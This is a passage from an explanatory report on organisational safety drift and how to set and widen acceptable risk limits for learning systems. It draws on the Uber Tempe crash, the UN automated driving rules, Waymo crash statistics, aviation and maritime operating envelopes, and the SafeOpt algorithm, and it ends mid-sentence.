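Researchers have turned Rasmussen's diagram into a system dynamics model, a computer simulation in which quantities affect one another through feedback loops. Pressure for better performance shifts the limit that the simulated organisation treats as acceptable, until the organisation is running a very high risk of catastrophe. The simulation reproduces the behaviour Rasmussen described in various scenarios, so the pressures he named are enough to produce drift. It can't establish that they caused any real accident, because the modellers built those pressures into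 it.

Investigators of real accidents have the opposite problem, since they start from the outcome. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that departures from procedure may be as common before safe outcomes as before accidents. If crews depart from procedure on 90% of flights, investigators will find a departure before about 90% of accidents, even if departures don't affect safety. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, adds that variation in how people work usually produces a "drift to success", as they learn to handle situations that the rules didn't cover.

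Both objections are reasons not to treat every broken rule as drift. Rasmussen would largely agree, because he considered written instructions an unreliable standard for judging real work. According to the overview of this literature, broken rules are also only one part of drift, which includes changes in people's priorities and in how they perceive risk. Better evidence would be measurements taken as a safeguard declined, before anything went wrong, such as the hospital's falling share of double-checked scans.

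The model is also hard to prove wrong. Its defenders can explain an accident by saying the organisation had drifted, and a lack of accidents by saying that perhaps it hasn't drifted far enough yet or a safety campaign is holding it back. Testing the model requires a prediction made in advance. For example, the hospital group could predict that double-checking will decline faster in departments with tighter budgets. If budgets made no difference, Rasmussen's cost pressure would not explain the decline there.

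*Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) proposes a way to measure drift in the operation of software. Many useful signals are shares of a whole, such as how a team divides its effort, and ordinary methods of spotting anomalies can fail to distinguish a harmless trade-off from a growing risk. For example, cutting work on new features from 60% of a team's time to 50% is a modest change, but cutting testing from 12% to 2%, also a drop of ten percentage points, almost ends testing. The method requires the team to declare its limits beforehand, which would help with the problem of hindsight. It is not yet known whether the method reduces violations of those limits.

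### The death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Experimental software was driving the car, a Volvo, and one operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both the car and the company.

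According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

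The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had been worried about false alarms, so the software waited one second before it could brake. By then, the hardest braking it was allowed to use would not have prevented the collision, and it was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the impact. Instead, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

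| Safeguard | State at the time of the crash | Did it loosen over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking | Off whenever Uber's software was driving | No, this was part of the test car's design |
| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Delayed by a second, and unavailable for softening a crash | No, this was also a design choice |
| A second operator in the car | Absent | Yes, Uber removed the second operator in autumn 2017 |
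| Video checks on operators | Infrequent, and usually after somebody had reported a problem | Unclear |

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on and its sensors working ideally. In 17 of 20 variations the car missed the woman, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. Uber and Volvo had considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Engineers solved both problems after the crash.

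Uber's decision to remove the second operator fits Rasmussen's account well. That operator had sat in the passenger seat, watching the car's path and noting unusual events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet, gave both jobs to the driver, and could then run more test cars. The NTSB found that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a layer of protection.

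The operator's behaviour also fits this pattern. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look away, on the same road about 23 minutes before the crash, lasted 26.5 seconds without incident. Uber had used operator-facing cameras to identify 18 operators who broke its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video. She had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

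The NTSB found the company deficient in all four components of a safety management system (SMS). The company also had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations had those duties in addition to other work. The company tested for drugs only sporadically, and its only communication with operators about fatigue was one memo to their supervisors.

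These gaps look like safeguards that a young company had not yet built, so "drift" describes them poorly. Uber had founded the group only in 2015. The company knew that jaywalkers were a hazard. It used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. Yet the software had no provision for them. Tempe therefore involved drift in a system that was inadequate from the start. A company that looks only for departures from its baseline won't find a safeguard that was missing when it set the baseline.

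The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and attributed the contributing factors to the company's poor safety culture. The website Visual Expert finds the choice of probable cause surprising, since the NTSB accepts that people are very bad at monitoring automation. Rasmussen had warned that after an accident it is always easy to find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasized the company's role more, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" in ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*.

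When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, each car carried two people, and the top speed was 25 miles an hour instead of 45. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system now sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, which is close to Rasmussen's idea of a visible boundary. Uber also began to build a safety management system, as the NTSB had recommended, which it expected to take four to five years. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving group, and the NTSB closed the recommendation on 26 April 2024, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

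### When the environment drifts as well

Practical drift happens inside an organisation, but a learning system can also be affected by environment drift, a change in its operating conditions or data, or in the relation between its inputs and the right outputs. A hospital's new scanner may produce grainier images than those used to train the program, or a disease may begin to look different, so that an image that used to indicate a healthy patient no longer does. A hospital can reverse practical drift by restoring its checks, but after environment drift it may need to retrain the program or restrict its use.

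*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that AI services typically fail by getting worse rather than by stopping, so a firm that depends on one should define in advance what level of performance is unacceptable. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) cites Rasmussen in support of time-limited certificates, which would lapse automatically when a system drifted out of compliance. Both ideas depend on somebody noticing the decline. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that organisational problems, such as weak control of changes or automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's answer), can affect whether anyone detects a technical failure.

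Practical drift can hide environment drift. Suppose the hospital's program clears 20,000 scans a year, 40 of them wrongly. Radiologists double-check a random 40% of the cleared scans and catch every mistake among them. They find 16, and the other 24 patients go home with an undiagnosed disease. Three and a half years later, management has cut the double-checking to about 20%, and a new scanner has doubled the program's mistakes to 80. The radiologists again find 16, but now 64 patients go home undiagnosed. A manager who tracks the number of mistakes found will see no change. With the old scanner, the same cut would have reduced the number found to 8, which would have looked like an improvement.

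Staff can also hide environment drift by adapting well. Suppose the radiologists notice that the new scanner gives odd results and start double-checking 70% of the cleared scans. They now miss 30% of the program's 80 mistakes, so 24 patients go home undiagnosed, the same number as before, even though the program makes twice as many mistakes. The patients' safety depends on extra work that may not appear in any plan. If a new manager returns the checking to 40%, the number of undiagnosed patients will double to 48.

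The hospital can tell these changes apart by using the number of scans double-checked as the exposure. The radiologists originally found 2 mistakes per 1,000 checks. With the new scanner they find 4 per 1,000, whether they check 20% of the cleared scans or 70%. This comparison works only if they choose the scans at random. If they pick suspicious-looking scans, the rate will also depend on how well they pick.

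## How can an acceptable level be set when there is no agreed figure?

The hospital's 20% limit followed from an existing acceptance criterion, which most learning systems don't have. A regulator can borrow a criterion from several traditions, but the same system may be acceptable under one and unacceptable under another. Suppose the driverless shuttle causes 1.5 injuries per million miles on a route where the buses it replaced caused 2.

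### Five criteria and one shuttle

The simplest approach is to name a figure. A *target level of safety* is a maximum rate of accidents or failures. Aircraft designers work to one: a failure that would be catastrophic must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this from the record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those came from failures of the aircraft's systems, or one in 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the total among them:

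1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Their own guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. The target still works well for parts with known failure rates, because engineers can calculate a combined rate from them. Engineers have no such rates for a learned component, and counting its failures would take far too long. If the city sets a target of one injury per million miles, the shuttle fails to meet it.

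British law requires employers to reduce risk *as low as reasonably practicable*. Since a coal-mining case in 1949, courts have taken this to mean that an employer must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose the shuttles injure three people a year, and a second radar would prevent one injury every two years at a cost of £60,000 a year. If the city values preventing an injury at £50,000, the radar's benefit is worth £25,000 a year, and its cost is 2.4 times that. A regulator who considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit would make the operator fit the radar.

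Under this approach, an operator must keep improving the system while cheap precautions remain. But a system could have no affordable precautions left and still be very dangerous, so Britain's Health and Safety Executive also sets a ceiling. It normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable. With a learning system, it is hard to estimate what the radar would achieve, because that depends on how often the cameras fail in conditions that nobody has tested.

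French railways use a criterion called GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "at least as good overall". A new system must be at least as safe as a comparable one already in service. The shuttle meets this criterion, with 1.5 injuries against the buses' 2. A developer can compare a new version of its software with the previous one in the same way. The criterion is politically attractive because nobody has to defend a number of deaths. But a new system can meet it while keeping the old one's faults, and "overall" allows a gain in one place to offset a loss in another.

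A *human comparator* sets the level by the performance of a person doing the same job, and the result depends on which person. Imagine that tired or distracted drivers covered 10% of the bus miles and caused injuries at five times the rate of the others. If the alert drivers' rate is r, then:

0.9r + (0.1 × 5r) = 1.4r = 2

So r is about 1.43. The shuttle is 25% safer than the average bus driver but 5% more dangerous than an alert one.

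The last criterion, *absence of unreasonable risk*, is common in the car industry. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context according to society's moral concepts. This definition nearly restates the question of what risk is acceptable, but the criterion lets an assessor object to a particular defect in a system whose overall record is excellent.

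| Criterion | What the city compares the shuttle with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Target level of safety | 1 injury per million miles | Fails |
| As low as reasonably practicable | The cost and benefit of further precautions | Must fit the second radar |
| At least as good as the existing system | 2 injuries per million miles | Passes |
| Careful and competent driver | About 1.43 injuries per million miles | Narrowly fails |
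| Absence of unreasonable risk | The assessor's judgement | Depends on the assessor |

### Which human driver?

British law sets the safety standard for self-driving vehicles by comparison with human drivers. The Scottish Law Commission, working with its counterpart for England and Wales, considered three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Some of the people it consulted thought all three were too low. The commissions also discussed whether a standard should take account of how fairly it distributes risk, and whether anyone could measure that fairness.

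The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer with these vehicles than without them. The government must take particular account of the principles when it decides whether a vehicle can drive itself to an "acceptably safe standard". In June 2025, the Department for Transport called for evidence on what the principles should contain. It planned at the time to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

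British criminal law already defines careless driving as driving that falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver. A court can apply this test to a single manoeuvre, but it is much harder to turn into an accident rate, because careful drivers sometimes crash and accident statistics don't separate them from everyone else.

Waymo, which develops driverless taxis, compared its software with a simulated driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. Its researchers tested both in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. This test is closer to the legal standard than a comparison with average drivers. But Waymo built both the software and the simulated driver, and a set of fatal crashes from one suburb leaves out any new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

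### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules for automated driving. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the rules' central principle is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This principle combines two of the criteria above.

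The rules cover systems that can do all of the driving within their operational design domain (ODD), including those that require a person to take over elsewhere. They do not cover driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control.

There are two legal texts because countries approve vehicles in different ways. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation, now No. 185, is for the European Union, Japan, South Korea and other places where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation, now No. 26, is a template with a shared technical basis. The United States, China and Canada belong to the agreement under which it was made, and each decides whether to write it into national law.

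Regulation No. 185 can't take effect before late January 2027. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the framework was expected to be in force about a month after the vote, which was too soon for this regulation.

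#### The safety management system

A manufacturer must run a safety management system (SMS) that covers the vehicle's whole life, from development and production to use on the road. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's account of the draft Global Technical Regulation, adds that the system must include periodic independent audits, internal and external.

Much of this resembles aviation's framework. The drafters have been working on guidance to accompany the rules, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises their proposals. The guidance covers risk management, training plans, channels for safety communication and the safety policy. In that policy, the manufacturer states its principles and objectives, acknowledges the risks of the work, describes who is responsible for what, and explains how it will involve its staff in safety.

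#### The safety case

The safety case must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer has to describe the ODD, including its geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. It must then identify the hazards, show how it has dealt with them, and show that its testing was sufficient for the intended use.

The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Simulation can supply far more scenarios than the other two, so manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible and explain the simulators' limitations. An approval authority or assessor reviews all this and may require demonstrations, audits or more tests. A European Commission proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let the assessor choose test scenarios inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it.

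Another Commission proposal deals with how much testing is enough. It recommends considering the operating environment, the behaviours the vehicle needs, the types of scenario and the rules of the road together. According to a footnote, none of them alone can be used to document coverage robustly.

#### In-service monitoring and reporting

After selling the vehicles, the manufacturer must monitor their performance, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to revise its account of the hazards. Each vehicle must carry a data recorder that stores safety-related information in a standard format and protects it against tampering.

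The draft guidance includes templates for reports and thresholds for the most serious events. Some of the thresholds use the trigger of the vehicle's crash recorder, which gives them a physical definition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* also proposes that manufacturers report repeated departures from the driving requirements, which could reveal a problem before it causes a crash.

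The driving requirements contain few figures. One is that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". Others require the system to detect and respond to relevant objects, and to reduce the severity of a collision it can't avoid. Sidley finds no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft.

### Why the drafters avoided a pass mark

According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the texts rely more on the SMS, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass or fail tests. The European Union's earlier rules for fully automated vehicles contain performance requirements and tests, but the EU argued that manufacturers must supplement these with documentation because automated driving is so complex.

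If a car stops for a dummy pedestrian in 20 test runs out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to dummies like the one used in the tests. Manufacturers can also tune their software to a fixed list of tests.

There were also technological and legal reasons. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads work on safe autonomy at Warwick, welcomed rules that do not depend on a particular technology or use, in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) also preferred performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. The same technical content had to suit both European authorities, which approve vehicles before sale, and the United States, where manufacturers certify their own.

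### Does the manufacturer end up defining the limit?

A manufacturer could choose a lenient standard and then prove that it has met it. The proposed guidance on the competent and careful driver gives some grounds for this worry. Under the guidance, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept. They could start from data about real drivers or a description of how a good driver behaves, or combine approaches, and no approach is presumed better than the others.

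In the shuttle example, the operator would pass if it used all bus drivers as the reference and fail if it used only alert ones. The proposal says that data on drivers need to be appropriately selected and interpreted, so an authority would have grounds to object, but it would have no figure to cite.

The guidance on reporting is even vaguer. The engineering society SAE proposed that a performance issue should count as an unreasonable risk only when an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is one. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, refers to events "beyond expected variability or acceptable degradation". Neither summary gives a frequency, a severity or an acceptable amount of degradation, so the manufacturer would have to choose them to decide what to report.

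In a September 2026 paper, Britain lists requirements in the text that have no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that don't correspond to any requirement.

This is still some way from self-regulation, because the manufacturer has to write down its reference driver, assumptions and evidence, and an authority can reject them or demand more. Uber had no formal safety plan before the crash in Tempe. A written argument gives outsiders specific claims to challenge, and monitoring can later prove those claims wrong.

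Much then depends on whether the authority has staff who can find the weak step in a long technical argument. Under mutual recognition, if one country accepts a poor safety case, the others that apply the regulation will generally have to accept the approval too, and a manufacturer might apply wherever it expects the easiest review. The guidance should make authorities more consistent, but the World Forum is not due to vote on it until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

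The arguments for flexibility are much stronger for the choice of evidence than for the choice of level. Complexity is a good reason to let one company rely on simulation and another on road miles, but it doesn't explain why they should differ on how many injuries are acceptable. A regulator could set a maximum rate for injury crashes, which are common enough to count, and still let each manufacturer decide how to show that it will meet the limit. For deaths and unfamiliar hazards, the regulator would have to rely mostly on the safety case.

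Some countries may add more detail themselves. At a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft template, with additional and more detailed provisions. In the United States, federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text. Its road safety regulator is instead collecting comments on new voluntary guidance until July 2027.

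The drafters have begun a second phase, with proposals due by January 2029. One item is "end-to-end" driving, in which a single trained model does everything from perceiving the road to choosing a manoeuvre. Japan points out that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of accidents involving such systems, and the rules depend heavily on investigation. The European Commission wants to add an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

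The drafters are also still discussing whose injuries count. The organisation Sentient Futures asked them to include animals in the definition of "other road user". The rules already describe animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour, but some experts wondered whether including animals would mean a car had to respond to insects. The drafters agreed to return to the question.

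### What a fleet's record can establish

Driverless taxis have now covered enough distance for some direct comparisons with human drivers. A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to the end of January 2025. They took the crashes from reports that companies must file with the US government, and the mileage from Waymo's public figures. Their human benchmark used crashes involving the same kinds of vehicle, on the same kinds of road, in the places where Waymo operated.

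Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes involving any reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with a reported injury were 96% less frequent than the benchmark (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%), and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types studied.

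This is good evidence that the fleet caused less harm than ordinary traffic would have on those streets. Company employees wrote the paper, but outsiders can check much of the data. A more important limitation for anyone applying the British or UN standard is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A reduction as large as 96% could shrink considerably against a stricter benchmark and still be a reduction, but a system that beat average drivers by only 20% might not beat careful ones at all.

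Deaths were still too rare to compare the fleet's death rate with that of human drivers. At the American death rate, human drivers would average about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, and would have a 54% chance of causing none. The right benchmark would differ somewhat, since the national figure includes motorways and country roads, but with either benchmark the fleet would need to drive several times as far to allow a comparison.

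The same caution applies to uncommon types of crash, where "no significant increase" is weak evidence of safety. If human drivers would average one crash of some type, a fleet twice as dangerous would average two, but it would still have one or none about 41% of the time.

Near misses are more common than crashes, and the European Commission has tested whether they and other warning signs could serve as safety performance indicators (SPIs). It used a set of American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. For a crash and a stretch of normal driving picked at random, ranking them by distance to the vehicle ahead would rate the crash as riskier 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking them by the time left before a collision would do so 83.2% of the time. Such indicators can give early warning of risk, but a regulator would still have to decide how many close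 approaches are too many. The results also come from human driving, and an automated car may be able to follow more closely without the same danger.

### How an average can mislead

Suppose human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles in all conditions. An automated system has two thirds of that rate in 90% of its driving and twice the human rate in the other 10%. Over 10 million miles, the results are:

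| Conditions | Miles | Crashes with human drivers | Crashes with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9 million | 27 | 18 |
| Difficult | 1 million | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 10 million | 30 | 24 |

The system is 20% better overall, and a city that adopted it would have six fewer crashes. But if the difficult tenth is driving after dark in badly lit districts, the people who live there face twice the danger so that others can face less. Comparing total crashes can't settle this question of fairness, which the law commissions raised.

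The average also depends on where the fleet drives. If difficult conditions grow from 10% of the miles to 25%, the system will have 15 crashes in ordinary conditions and 15 in difficult ones, and this total of 30 eliminates its advantage even though the software hasn't changed. An operator that avoids difficult conditions altogether will accurately report a 33% improvement, but that figure can't be used to predict what will happen when the service expands.

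Some dangers don't appear in crash statistics. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Waymo issued a software recall in December. A child could easily have been crossing, but nobody was hurt, so these events did not worsen the injury rate. Absence of unreasonable risk is a more useful criterion here than any comparison of averages, because it lets a regulator object to the behaviour without waiting for an injury.

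A stricter rule would require the system to match human drivers in each important condition as well as overall, which would take much more evidence. If difficult driving makes up a tenth of the miles, the fleet must drive ten times as far to provide as much evidence about difficult driving as about its driving overall. Dividing the record into too many conditions also produces false alarms. With 20 separate conditions and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, a system exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 64% chance of appearing worse in at least one.

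The regulator can limit this problem by naming a few conditions in advance, such as darkness, heavy rain and roads near schools. If the fleet has driven too few miles in one of these conditions to show that it is safe enough, the regulator can bar it from driving in that condition, or allow only a few vehicles to do so, until there is more evidence.

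## How can a first operating envelope be drawn and then widened?

An operating envelope is the set of conditions and behaviour within which a system is allowed to operate for now. The city chooses the driverless shuttle's envelope, so it may not match the shuttle's performance boundary, which is 6 millimetres of rain an hour but has not been discovered. A limit of 3 millimetres would leave a wide margin, while a limit of 8 would let the shuttle run in conditions where it fails its acceptance criterion. Because the city doesn't know the boundary, it has to base the first envelope on what the shuttle is for and where it has already worked. Experience within that envelope can then justify widening it.

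### From intended use to a table of conditions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two sets of conditions in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. The *operational domain* covers the whole system, while the *operational design domain* (ODD) covers only the part that learned from data. The ODD has to be more detailed because developers use it to decide what data to collect. Carmakers use the same term for the whole vehicle's conditions.

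EASA is now working towards binding rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the European Union's AI Act. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its guidance, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the 2024 text to more techniques and to operations in which the human user is remote or absent. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what the boundaries of the intended domain are and what the system should not be used for.

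The 2024 guidance sets objectives but doesn't prescribe a method for meeting them. Werner, Christensen and colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, propose one in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). They demonstrate it on PYCASX, a program that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and advises a manoeuvre. The system PYCASX imitates stores its advice in tables too large for current aircraft computers, so PYCASX compresses them with neural networks, some for vertical advice and others for horizontal.

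The method has five steps:

1. Describe the intended use: who will use the system, for what, and how typical situations unfold, including some in which the system is outside its limits.
2. Turn that description into the operational domain, a table of conditions grouped into fixed surroundings, weather and communications, and moving things. Each row includes or excludes something.
3. Break the system into functions and mark the learned ones. In PYCASX, only the functions that work out the advice use learning. Conventional equipment detects other aircraft and alerts the pilots.
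4. Go through the table row by row and decide what each condition means for each learned part. This produces the design domains.
5. Choose the model's inputs and structure to suit.

The fourth step changes the table considerably, as a few rows from the PYCASX example show:

| Condition | Whole system | Networks that give vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 10,000 to 66,000 feet | Up to 10,000 feet above or below the other aircraft |
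| Vertical speed of each aircraft | Up to 5,000 feet a minute, up or down | The same |
| Bad weather | Excluded | No entry |
| Satellite positioning | Required | No error |
| Pilot | On board or remote | Reacts in 0 seconds |

The networks don't need height above sea level as an input, since only the vertical gap between the two aircraft affects the advice. The largest gap they need to cover can be calculated from the other rows. The networks cover the next 60 seconds, and two aircraft approaching each other vertically at 5,000 feet per minute each will close 10,000 feet in that time. The developers therefore need data on gaps of up to 10,000 feet.

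In the last row, Werner and colleagues follow earlier research in setting the pilot's reaction time to zero, which is reasonable in a demonstration. But no pilot reacts instantly, so on a literal reading every real flight is outside the domain. At the fastest closing speed, a pilot who takes five seconds to respond loses 833 feet of separation. Before this program could be used on an aircraft, its makers would have to change that row to a realistic range and show that the advice still came early enough.

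### Ranges, combinations and data

After setting a range, the developer has to check that there are enough data in every part of it. Suppose the shuttle's table permits rain of up to 5 millimetres an hour, and the developer has records of 10,000 trips, but only 20 of them in rain above 4 millimetres. The data span the whole range, but if the software fails on one trip in ten in such rain, there is a 12% chance that none of those 20 trips includes a failure. A model's test results apply in service only if the conditions there follow the same distribution as those in the tests, so the DLR table has a column for the distribution of each condition as well as its limits. For PYCASX, Werner and colleagues could fill in this column only for conditions that never vary, because the other distributions depend on data that nobody has collected yet.

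The training data can usefully include conditions outside the envelope. A shuttle that must stop at 5 millimetres could learn from recordings made at 10, which may make it more reliable at 5.

Combinations of conditions cause more trouble, because the table permits each condition it includes together with every permitted value in every other row. If the shuttle completes 50 successful test runs in rain by day and 50 on dry nights, the developer has evidence for permitting both rain and darkness. The table then also permits rain at night, in which the shuttle has never run. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their format can't express a limit that depends on another condition or on time. The developer could write separate tables for day and night, each with its own rain limit. That works for one or two such conditions, but each further one at least doubles the number of tables.

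### What happens on leaving the envelope

Under the DLR method, operators may not use the system in an excluded condition and must switch it off if one arises. This suits a program that only gives advice, because the pilots can keep flying without it. A shuttle full of passengers, however, needs time to stop somewhere safe. Suppose its limit is rainfall of 5 millimetres an hour, and it takes ten minutes to reach a stop and let people off. If rainfall can increase by 0.1 millimetres an hour each minute, it could rise by 1 millimetre an hour in that time, so the shuttle must start leaving service when rainfall reaches 4 millimetres an hour.

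This problem is harder for ships because a ship in mid-ocean has nowhere to pull over. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a non-mandatory safety code for autonomous cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a committee was due to start planning a trial period in December 2026. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

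IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) has two layers, much like EASA's guidance. The operational envelope describes what the whole ship can and can't do, including where it may sail, in what weather and traffic, and how people and software divide the work. Each autonomous system on board also has its own operational design domain, and should be able to detect whether it is still inside it. The two layers matter because one system can leave its domain while the ship as a whole remains safe. Here is how the code would apply to a ship that steers by cameras and radar:

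| Event | State of the ship | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fog blinds the cameras, but the radar works | Degraded, but inside an envelope that permits radar alone | Carry on |
| The radar fails too | Outside the envelope | Enter a predefined fallback state, such as holding position |
| The engine fails, so the ship can't hold position | Beyond the fallback state | Start a contingency plan, such as calling a tug |

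A ship that has left its envelope but isn't in a fallback state is in an "unsafe state". Designers also have to assess the risk of each fallback state, since holding position in a busy shipping lane could be riskier than sailing on slowly.

Unlike a provisional permission, the code's envelope is supposed to contain the conditions in which the ship *can* operate safely, so anyone drawing it must already have an idea of the performance boundary. The standard of safety is the level "expected of a conventional ship". Because this is a comparison and not a figure, each government has to judge whether a proposed envelope meets it.

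### Widening in small steps

Test pilots have long experience of widening an envelope when a mistake could be fatal. They look for dangers such as flutter, a vibration that the airflow amplifies and that can break up an aircraft within seconds. The crew of a new aircraft starts at moderate speeds, where engineers are most confident in their calculations. At each speed the crew shakes the structure slightly, and the engineers measure how quickly the vibration dies away.

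Suppose the damping is 8% at 300 knots, 7% at 320 and 6% at 340. A straight line through these points predicts 5% at 360. If the engineers have decided not to go below 3%, they can clear the crew to fly at 360 knots, but not yet at 380. If the damping measured at 360 is 4%, it is still above the minimum, but the engineers should stop and find out why their prediction was wrong, because the next drop could be larger. Each step therefore tests the theory as well as the aircraft. Learned systems usually have no comparable theory, and they can fail abruptly between test points.

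Driverless taxi companies also proceed in stages, usually starting with a safety driver in the car and later carrying passengers without one. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public service. In June 2022 it let Cruise charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco. The cars could carry paying passengers only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles an hour, and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 the state allowed paid rides throughout the city at any hour.

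A service can grow by adding vehicles or by accepting new conditions. Going from 10 cars to 100 in familiar conditions leaves the risk per mile roughly the same, though total harm rises with the mileage. A new condition, such as daytime driving, can change the risk per mile itself, so it makes sense to try it with the 10 cars first. If daytime driving turns out to be twice as dangerous as expected, a tenth as many people will be harmed as would be with 100 cars.

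Under the maritime code, a government may similarly issue a provisional certificate, valid for a set period and testing area, that lets a ship begin operating before its full-scale tests are complete. The ship's individual systems must first pass their own tests, and the ship should have extra protection during the trials. The code has no rule for how much larger the area may become after a successful trial. There is no general rule for driverless taxis either, so companies and regulators negotiate the size of each step.

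### A rule for the size of the step

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm that calculates how far each step may go. It is designed to search for the best setting without ever trying one that performs below a threshold. The researchers applied it to film recommendations and to electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a badly chosen setting can cause pain.

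The user supplies a threshold *h*, at least one setting already known to be safe, and a limit *L* on how fast performance can change from one setting to the next, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. It fits a Gaussian process to the measurements so far. This is a statistical model of an unknown curve, in which similar settings tend to perform similarly and the uncertainty grows with distance from the measurements. For each setting *x* it gives a lower bound ℓ(*x*) and an upper bound *u*(*x*) on performance.
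2. It expands the safe set. A new setting *x*′ joins if it is close enough to some setting *x* already in the set:

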